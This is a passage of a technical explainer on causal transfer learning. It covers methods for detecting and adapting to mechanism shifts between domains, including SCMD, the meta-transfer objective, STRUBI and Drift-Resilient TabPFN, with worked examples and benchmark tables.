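| Pooled data, ignoring the domain | about 0.65 nats |

The search's most probable answer was the exact GCD in about 99% of cases, against 74% for the learner with target data only.

The gaps in nats look small because the label is very noisy. The paper estimates that at least 90% of the target labels are the exact GCD, in which case an ideal predictor would have a loss of only about 0.5 nats. But the target-only learner's loss was levelling off at about 2.01 nats, not far below the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Noise from each step evidently accumulates along the chain. A learner could therefore improve on uniform guessing by only about 0.3 nats, and after 1,000 cases the target-only learner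 was still almost half of that short.

### What the search costs

The theory covers only discrete variables and requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, which is why the arithmetic has to be noisy. It also assumes that the order of the positions is known, which is natural for sequences, and that there are no hidden common causes. If there are hidden common causes, a shared rule may not transfer, as in the bow example.

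Computation is a more immediate obstacle. Ten source positions and ten target positions can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways, not counting the possible graphs. Yet one test ran the search on chains of up to 64 positions. The paper describes a full enumeration, but the program probably chose the rule and inputs for one position at a time, which is possible when the intermediate steps are recorded.

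Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also built a neural network version. One part of the network sorts the source positions by rule, another selects the inputs for each position, and a shared part predicts the value from the rule and inputs. In the target, the shared part stays frozen and the network relearns only the choice of rules and inputs. On random chains with matching rules, the network's loss was 0.1 to 0.3 nats higher than that of the symbolic search. When the source lacked the rule, the network's performance dropped to that of training on target data alone. They did not test natural language because the causal graph behind a sentence is unknown.

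The table of matches, like the markers in a selection diagram, does not record how large a difference is, so a source rule that differs slightly from the target's counts as missing.

### When mechanisms change a little

A theory for linear models gives credit for near matches. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, study linear SCMs in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. With d features, a learner that has only target data needs on the order of d labels. Ha and Chen ask how many it needs when the shift has a smaller dimension r, and what r counts depends on the kind of shift:

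| What differs in the target | What r counts | Starting model | Other data needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden factors disturb the features and the label | The hidden factors | A source model that avoids the disturbed directions | Unlabelled target cases |
| Some features influence other features differently | Those features | Ordinary regression on the source | A very large source sample |
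| The label affects the features differently | The independent directions of change | A model of the feature combinations that relate to the label in the same way in every source | At least r + 1 source domains |

In each case, about r target labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, when the other data are plentiful. Ha and Chen also prove that no method with the same data can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The unlabelled examples help only because the label causes the features. If the features caused the label, their distribution in the target would give no information about how the label depends on them.

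The case of changed influences between features shows where the saving comes from. The coefficients of the best linear predictor are:

```
β = s · (I − Bᵀ) Σ⁻¹ b
```

The vector b holds the label's effects on the features, Σ is the covariance of the features' noise, and s is a number that is the same in both domains. Column j of B holds the effects of feature j on the other features. If five columns of B change, only five entries of β change, so the learner can correct those and take the rest from the source.

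The number of changed mechanisms would be a misleading guide to how many labels are needed. In Ha and Chen's simulation with r = 5, the five features influence all the later ones, so the equations of 99 out of 100 features change, and a selection diagram would mark each of them. The number of labels needed still scales with r.

That simulation used 100 features, 100 target labels for fine-tuning and another 100 for choosing settings. These are the average excess errors:

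| Method | Hidden factors (r = 5) | Influences between features (r = 5) | Effects of the label (r = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source regression, no target labels | 53.6 | 1.82 | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning designed for hidden factors | 0.28 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| Fine-tuning designed for influences between features | 1.14 | 0.075 | 2.07 |
| Fine-tuning designed for effects of the label | 54.6 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
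| Best candidate on held-out labels | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Target data only, 2,000 to 2,500 labels | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning for the wrong kind of shift can be as bad as not adapting at all. An analyst who does not know which kind applies can run every version and choose among them using held-out labels, as in the digit example. Here, that did nearly as well as knowing the kind of shift. With 100 labels, ordinary regression on target data alone gave average errors above 1,000 in all three settings. This comparison exaggerates the new methods' advantage, because ordinary regression is extremely unstable when it has as many coefficients as cases.

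The gains on real data are smaller. Ha and Chen used a laboratory device that sends light through polarisers to sensors, and predicted the setting of the light source from ten other variables. With 40 labels for training, the held-out choice reduced the error from 0.054 to 0.046, from 0.054 to 0.050 and from 0.066 to 0.057 in three kinds of shift. The held-out choice also used 40 more labels that the target-only regression did not. Ten coefficients are not hard to learn from 40 cases, so there was little room for improvement. There was more room in predicting the moisture of corn from spectra, which have many more features. With 24 labels for training and 12 for the choice, the method cut the error from 0.036 to 0.020 for one pair of instruments, matching a target-only model that had 56 labels.

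## Two variables, two possible arrows

Most of the methods so far start from a given causal graph and changed set. An analyst who has neither cannot always learn them by comparing data from the two tasks, even with only two variables and unlimited data.

### Opposite arrows, same data

Le Goff and Devijver (2025), in *SCMD*, give a pair of models that shows why. In model 1, X causes Y. In model 2, Y causes X:

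```
model 1:   X := U_X                      Var(U_X) = 1
           Y := a X + U_Y                Var(U_Y) = 1

model 2:   Y := U_Y                      Var(U_Y) = 1 + a²
           X := a/(1 + a²) · Y + U_X     Var(U_X) = 1/(1 + a²)
```

The noise terms are independent and normal with mean zero, so X and Y are jointly normal in both models. Two means, two variances and a covariance completely determine such a distribution. The means are all zero, and the rest also agree:

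```
             model 1     model 2
Var(X)       1           a²/(1 + a²)² · (1 + a²) + 1/(1 + a²) = 1
Var(Y)       a² + 1      1 + a²
Cov(X, Y)    a           a/(1 + a²) · (1 + a²) = a
```

Such models, which statisticians call observationally equivalent, differ only under intervention. With a = 3, Y averages 3 in model 1 when X is set to 1, and 0 in model 2, where X has no effect on Y. If model 1 described the source and model 2 the target, observational data from the two would look the same, and an analyst who applied the source's effect of X to the target would be wrong by 3 units.

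The tie arises for linear normal variables and for categorical variables with unrestricted probability tables, as Le Priol and colleagues point out, but not for every kind of model.

### A distance between causal models

Le Goff and Devijver propose the Structural Causal Model Distance (SCMD), which measures how far apart two SCMs are. The user chooses a value for each variable. For every ordered pair of variables, the method sets the first to its chosen value in both models and measures the difference between the resulting distributions of the second. SCMD is the sum of these differences.

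Nobody has to run the interventions. The method calculates their results from ordinary records, adjusting for the direct causes of the variable that it sets. To compare two distributions it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a similarity function k that is large for values close together and small for distant ones. If A and A′ are independent draws from one distribution and B and B′ from the other, then:

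```
MMD² = E k(A, A′) + E k(B, B′) − 2 E k(A, B)
```

With a suitable k, this is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

In their main example, the source is model 1 with a = 3. One target has the same arrow but a slope of 5, and the other is model 2 with a = 3. The table compares SCMD with the MMD between the joint distributions and with an older measure, the structural intervention distance, which depends only on the graphs. The last two rows follow from the equations.

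| | Same arrow, slope 5 | Opposite arrow, same data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD between the joint distributions | 0.05 | 0 |
| Structural intervention distance | 0 | 2 |
| SCMD, with X and Y each set to 1 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Squared error when the source model predicts Y from X in the target's records (best possible: 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Error in the effect of raising X by 1 | 2 | 3 |

SCMD is above zero in both columns, while each of the older measures misses one of the differences. SCMD ranks the columns correctly by difficulty of transfer for someone planning to change X, but the ranking is reversed for someone who only wants to predict Y from X in observational data, because the source model still predicts well when the joint distribution is the same.

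Le Goff and Devijver call SCMD a practical proxy for transferability, but none of their experiments trains a model in one environment and measures its error in another. Their evidence on real data is indirect and comes from measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in 7,466 immune cells under nine chemical treatments. Adding a drug that acts on Akt, a protein near the end of the causal graph, barely changed SCMD. Drugs that act near the start of the graph changed it a lot, whereas MMD was about the same for many pairs of treatments. The SCMD results fit the biology, but they also show that a single changed mechanism can produce a large distance if enough variables lie downstream of it.

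SCMD needs records from both environments and the causal graph of each, and it assumes no hidden common causes. In the right-hand column above, the data are the same, so the whole distance comes from the two graphs the user entered. SCMD can therefore measure the consequences of a reversed arrow, but it cannot detect the reversal itself.

SCMD also depends on the chosen values. Le Goff and Devijver state that it is zero only if the two models are the same, but their formula gives zero for slopes of 3 and 5 when the chosen value of X is 0. Averaging over many values, which they also propose, avoids this. The estimates are also noticeably biased. For the opposite arrows, the general-purpose estimator averaged 1.00 with 10,000 samples, while the exact value is 0.89.

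### How a shift can break the tie

Suppose model 1 is true with a = 3, and in a second task the average of X rises from 0 to 2 while nothing else changes.

| | Original task | Second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of X | 0 | 2 |
| Average of Y for a given X | 3X | 3X |
| Average of Y | 0 | 6 |
| Average of X for a given Y | 0.3Y | 0.3Y + 0.2 |

If X causes Y, one mechanism has changed. If Y causes X, two have changed, in ways that happen to leave the relation of Y to X unchanged. The data are compatible with both explanations, so the only reason to prefer the first is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which favors explanations with fewer changes.

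Bengio and colleagues turned this preference into a learning method in 2019. Suppose A causes B, each variable has ten values, and only the distribution of A changes. The correct model then has 9 parameters to relearn and the reversed model has up to 99, so the correct model should need fewer examples to adapt.

They first trained both models on plenty of data from one distribution, and the two fit it equally well. They then changed the distribution of A at random and let both models adapt to the new data, one example at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the correct model adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and closed once both models had enough data to learn the new distribution.

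The meta-transfer objective uses this gap as evidence about the arrow. The learner holds a belief p that A causes B, and writes it as p = σ(g), where σ is the function that maps any number g to a probability between 0 and 1. An episode is one changed distribution with a short run of examples. In each episode:

1. Both models start from their trained parameters.
2. Each model assigns a probability to the next example, then takes a gradient step on it.
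3. At the end of the episode, multiplying each model's probabilities gives its score, L(A→B) or L(B→A).
4. The learner adjusts g to reduce the regret.

```
regret = −log[ p · L(A→B) + (1 − p) · L(B→A) ]
gradient with respect to g = σ(g) − σ(g + Δ),   Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A)
```

The term σ(g + Δ) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the episode, so each step moves p part of the way towards that value. If p starts at 0.5 and Δ is 2, Bayes' rule gives 0.88, and one step with a learning rate of 1 moves p to 0.59. Over many episodes, p converges to 1 if the A→B model has the higher average log score, and to 0 otherwise.

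In the experiments, p approached 1 within 500 episodes, both for variables with 10 values and for variables with 100. When neural networks replaced the tables and the learner had to decide on each possible arrow separately, it needed only 50 to 100 episodes. Bengio and colleagues also showed the learner only a rotated mixture of A and B, and it learned both the direction of the arrow and how to undo the rotation. However, each episode is a separate change to the same system, and while a laboratory might produce hundreds of such changes, an analyst comparing two cities has only one.

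### When the advantage fails

Only the cause changed in these experiments. Bengio and colleagues noted that the advantage would be smaller if the mechanism of B changed instead, because the correct model would then have to relearn 90 parameters. Le Priol and colleagues explain why the advantage can even reverse.

For categorical variables, they start from a standard bound on the average error of gradient descent after n examples:

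```
error ≤ ( D/c + c B² ) / (2 √n)
```

Here c sets the step size, B limits the size of the gradients, and D is the squared distance between a model's starting parameters and the best ones for the new data. Only D differs between the two arrows. The parameters are scores s, which are log probabilities up to a constant.

When the cause changes, Le Priol and colleagues prove that D is at least K times as large for the reversed model, where K is the number of values. With ten values, that is a factor of ten or more. When the effect changes, they assume that it becomes independent of the cause and takes a new distribution with scores s*:

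```
correct arrow:    D = Σ_x ‖ s(Y|x) − s* ‖²
reversed arrow:   D = ‖ s(Y) − s* ‖² + Σ_y ‖ s(X|y) − s(X) ‖²
```

The correct model must move all K of its rows to s*. The reversed model moves only one distribution to s*, and the rest of its adaptation does not depend on s*. If s* is far from the old distributions, the correct model starts further from its target and adapts more slowly.

The simulations used variables with 20 possible values, 100 random starting distributions and a separately tuned step size for each model. With random distributions of the kind Bengio and colleagues used, the correct model adapted much faster after a change to the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after a change to the effect. The first gap was larger, so the correct model was still faster overall across an even mix of the two changes.

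But these distributions contain some information about the causal direction, because the effect tends to be more evenly spread than the cause. When Le Priol and colleagues removed this asymmetry, the correct model had only a slight advantage after a change to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after a change to the effect. Results were similar for ten-dimensional normal variables. For these variables, the correct model is guaranteed to start closer under one parameterization but not another, so adaptation speed depends partly on the choice of parameterization.

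Later studies gave modest support to the idea that causal models adapt faster. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models, with the updates concentrated in the parts that an intervention had changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extends the distance analysis to models with a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and finds that both directions adapt equally fast when only the distribution of that attribute changes. Adaptation speed is useful evidence of causal direction when the cause has changed, but the learner usually does not know what has changed.

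### Testing each mechanism for change

A more direct approach is to test each mechanism. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes a common procedure. An analyst pools the records from two domains, labels each record with its domain, and tests whether each variable is independent of the label given the variable's direct causes. If a variable is not independent, its mechanism has changed. The label plays the same role as the markers in a selection diagram.

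For two variables, these tests can also show which way the arrow points. In the example where the average of X rose to 2, Y is independent of the label given X, but X is not independent of the label given Y. A change in a single mechanism can explain this only if the arrow is X → Y. If both mechanisms had changed, neither independence would hold, and the tests could not distinguish the two directions.

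The tests often miss changes when a variable has many causes. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), the power of most tests falls sharply as the number of conditioning variables grows. A test based on partial correlation has degrees of freedom equal to the sample size minus the number of conditioning variables minus 3, so 40 patients and 20 direct causes leave only 17. With categorical variables, the cells of the contingency table become nearly empty. An analyst who misses a change will leave out a marker and treat a changed mechanism as shared, which is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary marker. A high p-value from a small target sample is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism transfers.

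A test for change also doesn't measure how much the change matters. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* describes a way to measure this for monitoring deployed models. The method replaces the mechanisms of some variables with their current versions, keeps the old versions of the others, and calculates how much of the shift each replacement reproduces. Between cities A and B, replacing only A's age distribution with B's reproduces the whole fall in recovery, from 63% to 50%. The method needs the causal graph because the graph defines which mechanisms can be replaced.

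*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews related methods that require less of the graph. Invariant causal prediction looks for sets of variables whose relation to one chosen outcome stays the same in every environment, and uses them to find the outcome's direct causes. The outcome's mechanism must stay the same across environments, and if the environments differ too little, the method may find only some of the causes. BACKSHIFT handles linear systems in which outside shifts add to the variables while the coefficients and baseline noise stay fixed. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's removes what they share, including the contribution of hidden common causes, and the remainder can reveal the coefficients if the shifts vary enough.

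### Three domains and no sparsity

In *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that every function stays the same across domains and every noise distribution changes. This replaces the assumption that few mechanisms change with nearly its opposite. A base domain and two others are then enough to determine the causal order, for any number of variables and almost any functions.

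The argument for two variables starts from X₁ := S₁ and X₂ := f(X₁, S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are noise and each pair of values (x₁, x₂) corresponds to exactly one pair (s₁, s₂). Take the logarithm of the probability density in the base domain and subtract the same quantity in another domain. The terms that depend only on f cancel, leaving a function of s₁ plus a function of s₂. Now increase x₂ slightly while holding x₁ fixed. Only s₂ moves, so the rate of change is:

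```
(a function of s₂ alone) × (how fast s₂ moves with x₂)
```

The factor on the right depends on f, which is the same in every domain. Dividing the rate for one comparison domain by the rate for the other cancels this factor, so we need two comparison domains. The ratio depends only on s₂ and is therefore independent of X₁. If we instead increase the cause, x₁, both noise terms change, and the ratio generally depends on X₂. The effect is the variable whose ratio is independent of the other variable.

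For larger systems, the algorithm uses this test to find a variable that causes no others, removes it, and repeats. Montagna and Locatello tried it on random systems of 3 to 20 variables, with 3,000 observations per domain. Each equation was linear or a random neural network, with normal noise, so the set included the kind of linear normal model that produces the tie. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true arrows with three variables and about 30% with twenty. Four standard methods did no better than a random order, but they use a single dataset and assume a simpler form for the noise.

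The requirement that every noise distribution changes is the hardest to meet. In the example where only the average of X changed, the theorem does not apply, although a simple independence test would determine the arrow's direction. Montagna and Locatello show that an analyst can detect from the data when some noise has stayed the same, but they do not establish how much of the graph the analyst could then recover. They also assume no hidden common causes, and present the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

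### One change and a hidden cause

With a hidden common cause, data from two domains may narrow the answer to two possibilities and go no further. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study a linear model with a hidden cause U of both treatment T and outcome Y:

```
T := α U + U_T
Y := β T + γ U + U_Y
```

They want the treatment effect β, which they assume is the same in both domains. They also assume that exactly one other thing changes, namely α, γ, or the noise distribution of T or of U. Moments, which are averages of products such as T², TY and Y², then help to show which one it was. If γ changed, the distribution of Y differs between the domains while that of T does not. Otherwise, they compare two ratios, where Δ is the difference between the domains:

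```
ratio 1 = ΔE[TY] / ΔE[T²]
ratio 2 = ΔE[Y²] / ΔE[TY]
```

If α changed, the ratios generally differ. If one of the noise distributions changed, they are equal, but the analyst cannot tell which one changed. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.6, γ = 0.8, and every noise term has variance 1. Regressing Y on T within one domain gives 0.92, which is more than 50% above β. If the variance of the treatment's noise doubles in the other domain, both ratios equal β, or 0.6. If the variance of U doubles instead, both equal β + γ/α, or 2.2. If the noise is not normal, higher moments give the other candidate, so in either case the analyst has two candidates for β, 0.6 and 2.2, and cannot tell which is correct.

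If the noise of both T and U changes, the data no longer narrow the treatment effect even to a short list. Kivva and colleagues prove this by building a second pair of models in which the hidden cause and the treatment's noise swap roles. The new pair reproduces the data of both domains exactly, but its treatment effect is β + γ/α. The two normal models had the same problem, which here remains even with data from two tasks and non-normal noise.

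In simulations with exponential noise, their estimators converged to the true effect as the sample grew, while regression stayed biased at every sample size. With small samples, the new estimators were more variable. With logistic noise, they sometimes picked the wrong moment, and so the wrong formula, until the sample was large enough. The method also assumes that β is shared, which limits its use for transfer because analysts are often trying to find out whether the effect carries over.

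### Shifts that are not there

A test can also indicate that a mechanism differs between domains when it is the same in both. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* attributes this error to hidden common causes and to selection, where the data include only some cases, such as patients sick enough to be admitted to a hospital.

Its example of confounding has a variable X with an observed cause W and a hidden cause Z:

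```
X := α Z + γ W + U_X
```

If the average of Z rises by δ from one domain to another, the average of X for any given W rises by αδ. With α = 2 and δ = 0.5, the average of X rises by 1 although the equation for X has not changed. This matters for predicting X from W, because a model from the first domain will be off by 1, but not for estimating the effect of W on X, which is still γ.

Selection can make several mechanisms appear to change at once. Suppose age affects how severe an illness is among people in a town, and the town's hospital admits only patients whose severity exceeds a threshold. If the hospital raises the threshold, admitted patients become sicker for their age, and their age distribution changes too. Tests on the hospital's records would show a change in both the distribution of age and the distribution of severity given age, though neither has changed in the town.

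The variables that seem to change help distinguish confounding from selection. If only the hidden variable's mechanism changes, then, barring special coincidences, these variables are the children of the hidden cause under confounding, or all direct and indirect causes of the selection variable under selection. A set produced by selection therefore contains every ancestor of its members, which is usually not true of a set produced by confounding.

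The paper's algorithm, STRUBI, works in four steps:

1. Test each variable's mechanism for a change between every pair of domains.
2. For each variable, group the domains that seem to share a mechanism.
3. Find variables whose groupings resemble each other more than chance would explain.
4. Count how many of their ancestors are also in the set. If the set makes up at least 60% of itself and its ancestors together, label it selection, and otherwise confounding.

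The simulations used 3 to 13 variables and twice as many domains as variables. STRUBI made no errors when given the true groupings. It did worse with groupings estimated from the data, but it beat five other methods, and a learned graph worked about as well as the true one. The changes were easy to see because baselines moved between levels about 5 units apart and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. Differences between real hospitals would usually be much subtler.

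In a further test on the immune-cell data, removing the protein PKC from the records turned it into a hidden common cause. STRUBI correctly reported confounding and found three of the four variables that PKC affects directly, plus two that it affects indirectly. In another version, the researchers kept only the cells in the top fifth of PKC values before removing PKC. STRUBI correctly reported selection and found six of PKC's eight ancestors, along with three variables that are not ancestors in the standard graph.

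Confounding can also create a false shift when the hidden variable is perfectly stable. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* derives this for linear models. In a simplified version, X is a measured patient characteristic and U a hidden one, independent of X:

```
treatment:   T := α X + U + U_T
outcome:     Y := β X + τ T + U + U_Y
```

Regressing Y on X and T gives a coefficient of β − kα for X, where k is the share of Var(U) in Var(U) + Var(U_T). If k is one half and doctors in another city respond more strongly to X, so that α is 0.7 instead of 0.3, the coefficient of X falls by 0.2. An analyst would conclude that the outcome mechanism differs too, although only the doctors' response to X differs.

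The paper uses this link to look for hidden confounding. It estimates the treatment and outcome coefficients separately in each domain, then tests whether they are related across domains. They should be unrelated if the mechanisms vary independently and there is no hidden confounding. The test needs many domains because each one contributes one set of coefficients. A positive result could also mean that the mechanisms are linked or that the regression has the wrong form.

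### What each method needs

| Method | Data | Main assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCMD (Le Goff and Devijver) | Records from both tasks | Both graphs known, nothing hidden | A distance |
| Meta-transfer objective (Bengio and colleagues) | A large sample from one task, short samples from many changed versions | Changes mostly to the cause, nothing hidden | The direction of an arrow |
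| Independence tests with a domain label | Records from both tasks | Direct causes known, nothing hidden | The changed set |
| Score ratios (Montagna and Locatello) | Records from three domains | Functions fixed, all noise changes, nothing hidden | The causal order |
| Moments (Kivva and colleagues) | Records from two domains | Linear equations, one change, a shared treatment effect, usually non-normal noise | What changed, and one or two candidates for the effect |
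| STRUBI | Records from many domains | Sparse, independent changes and a graph, which may be learned | Sets of variables affected by confounding or selection |

Every method in the table needs records from each task it compares. An analyst with several source regions can use these methods to learn which arrows the regions share and which mechanisms tend to vary. The results only suggest what to expect in a region with no records, because a mechanism that has been stable in every source may still differ there.

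## A network pretrained on causal models that drift

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on millions of artificial datasets, each generated by a random SCM whose mechanisms change over time, and then applies it to real tables without further training. The user supplies labelled rows from past periods, and the network predicts the labels of later ones. The methods described so far need a causal graph, a changed set, or enough domains to learn them from, but this one needs none of these.

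### The simulator is the prior

Drift-Resilient TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a type of model that *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced. A PFN takes a whole dataset as input, some rows with labels and some without, and outputs probabilities for the missing labels. Its developers train it once, on simulated datasets in which they hide some labels. They adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the log loss on the hidden labels:

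```
loss(θ) = average over simulated datasets of  −log q_θ(y | x, D)
```

Here D is the set of labelled rows, and x and y are the features and hidden label of another row. After training, the weights stay fixed. A new dataset needs only one pass through the network, as *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) explains.

A made-up example shows why this approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose a simulator produces two kinds of disease equally often. Treated patients recover in 90% of cases of the first kind and 30% of the second. A dataset contains one treated patient, who recovered, and the network must predict whether the next one will. Among all simulated datasets that start this way, three quarters come from the first kind, so the next patient recovers in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of them. The log loss is lowest when the network outputs that frequency, which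 is also the answer from Bayes' rule. If the simulator produced the first kind nine times as often as the second, the prediction after the same observation would be 88%.

The simulator therefore does the job that the normal distribution around 6 days did in the earlier example of a learned prior. According to *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), minimising this loss pushes the network towards the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over all the tasks that could have produced the data:

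```
p(y | x, D) = Σ over tasks  p(y | x, task) · p(task | D)
```

The original TabPFN was trained on datasets generated by random SCMs, but the SCM behind each dataset never changed. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that networks trained this way rely on labelled and unlabelled rows following the same distribution, and can fail silently when they don't.

### From a random model to a prediction

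Helli and colleagues let the SCM drift. This is how one training dataset comes about, with a very small model and made-up numbers:

1. Draw a random SCM, for example with the arrows A → B, A → C and C → D.
2. Choose the features and the target at random. Say B and D are the features, and C, cut into two classes, is the target. A does not appear in the table, so it is a hidden common cause of B and C.
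3. Choose a few arrows that will drift, here only A → C.
4. Draw a second random SCM. Its input is the time period, and its outputs are the changes to the weights of the drifting arrows.
5. Draw the periods and the number of rows in each.
6. For each period, run the second SCM, update the weights of the first, and generate the rows by drawing fresh noise.
7. Split the dataset at some period. The network sees the earlier rows with labels and the later rows without, and predicts the missing labels. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

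Suppose the second SCM gives these weights:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of A → C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Labels | Given | Given | Given | Given | Hidden | Hidden |

If A raises B, high values of B go with high values of C at first and with low values of C by period 4. A classifier that pooled the four labelled periods would get the direction of this relationship wrong in the last two. The network is trained on many datasets whose early periods look like this one's. In some, the weight keeps falling, and in others it levels off or rises again. The best prediction averages over these futures, weighted by how often the simulator produces each. It usually becomes less certain further ahead, and Helli and colleagues observed the same pattern in the trained network.

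Their SCMs are larger than this, with random weights and nonlinear functions. Only a few arrows drift, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and their weights tend to change together because a second SCM controls them all. Since the drifting arrows can lie anywhere relative to the features and the target, a dataset may show a change in the features, in how common each label is, or in the relation between them. The graph does not change. Helli and colleagues concede that their second SCM is a heuristic and does not describe the way many real mechanisms change.

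Training the network on 30.72 million such datasets took about a week on eight GPUs. In one simple test, clusters of points moved from period to period. Four labelled periods were enough for the network to predict period 9 well, while the original TabPFN needed data from periods close to the test period.

### Results from 2024

Helli and colleagues tested the network on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets, after choosing its settings on 12 others. For each test dataset they made three random splits in time, trained on the earlier periods, and measured performance on held-out rows from those periods and on the later periods. They compared the network with the original TabPFN, three popular methods based on decision trees (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM), and a range of neural networks, including several designed for distribution shift. They tuned every competitor except TabPFN for 20 minutes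 per split, and tuning the tree methods for an hour did not noticeably improve them.

The table shows the average results when every method received the period as a feature. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. With two classes, it is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

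| | Accuracy, later periods | Accuracy, training periods | ROC AUC, later | ROC AUC, training | Calibration error, later | Calibration error, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.744 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Original TabPFN | 0.688 | 0.885 | 0.786 | 0.935 | 0.119 | 0.067 |
| CatBoost | 0.677 | 0.874 | 0.766 | 0.919 | 0.222 | 0.084 |
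| XGBoost | 0.664 | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.900 | 0.194 | 0.111 |
| LightGBM | 0.650 | 0.842 | 0.738 | 0.908 | 0.198 | 0.093 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.627 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.877 | 0.263 | 0.108 |

The drift-trained network gives up a little within the training period and gains 5.6 points of accuracy after it. Even so, it loses more than 13 points between the two. The averages also hide a large difference between the synthetic and the real datasets. These are the results for the later periods:

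| | Synthetic, best competitor | Synthetic, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real, best competitor | Real, Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| ROC AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

On real data, the network ranks examples about as well as the best competitor, but it is somewhat more accurate and its probabilities are better calibrated. The shifts in the synthetic datasets are smooth and regular, such as a circle sliding around inside a larger one. Helli and colleagues suggest that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate.

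### Tabular models under shift in 2026

The original TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 features. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), its current flagship, accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features. Such networks, now called tabular foundation models, lead the standard benchmarks, where training and test rows come from the same distribution.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested tabular foundation models on harder data, using 142 datasets and 11 models. Some datasets have temporal splits, where the test rows come later than the training rows. Others have grouped splits, where the test rows come from a hospital, country or customer missing from the training data, much like the rural region with no records. The foundation models did worse than tuned conventional models on both. Dataset size explains most of the temporal gap, since 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training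 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. After controlling for size, the foundation models were significantly worse only on the grouped splits.

Prior Labs then tuned its simulator towards grouped data, among other things. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on this benchmark overall, and its strongest variant beats the best conventional model on about four splits in five. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on the grouped, temporal and large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competitors on grouped and temporal datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

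A model can rank high and still lose a lot of accuracy, because every competitor may lose as much. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three datasets and report drops in ROC AUC of 0.003 to 0.060. The drops were largest for predicting lead in children's blood across poverty levels, and smallest for predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on the rest of the country. They also conclude that pretraining on real data makes models no more robust than pretraining on synthetic data. That comparison is unreliable, because they count Google's TabFM as trained on real data even though they describe its training datasets as synthetic.

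Average accuracy can also hide how poorly a model serves some groups after transfer. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) moved TabPFN between three US states. Average accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%, but accuracy in the worst-served group was 66.8% before the move and 64.2% after it. Adapting the model to protect that group raised the 64.2% to 68.3%, and another version raised it to 76.9%.

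*Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* finds that TabPFN leans towards the most common label in the training rows, and corrects the predicted probabilities afterwards. *TabDivER* (2026) shows that when the relation between features and label changes over time, selecting the training rows most similar to a new case may pick rows with outdated labels. *CaDrift* (2026) generates data streams from drifting causal models, on which TabPFN without any adaptation strategy was less resilient than stream learners that keep adapting.

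### Shifts outside the simulated family

Nguyen and colleagues also ran Drift-Resilient TabPFN on shifts that are mostly not gradual changes over time. These are some of the accuracies before and after the shift:

| Shift | Standard TabPFN | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease, Cleveland to Hungary | 82.4% → 66.8% | 81.8% → 65.6% |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 95.3% → 86.4% | 94.1% → 84.7% |
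| Objects, photographs to other artistic styles | 99.8% → 72.0% | 100% → 64.0% |
| Forest type, low to high elevation | 90.4% → 6.9% | 77.7% → 10.6% |

Across 15 comparisons, the drift-trained network was 1.4 points less accurate after the shift than the standard one. On the eight shifts that clearly hurt the standard model, it was 2.2 points less accurate. Part of the gap may arise because the standard model appears to be a version released a year later. The test is also far from what Helli and colleagues designed the network for, because the patients from Cleveland form a single domain, with no sequence of periods from which to extrapolate to Hungary.

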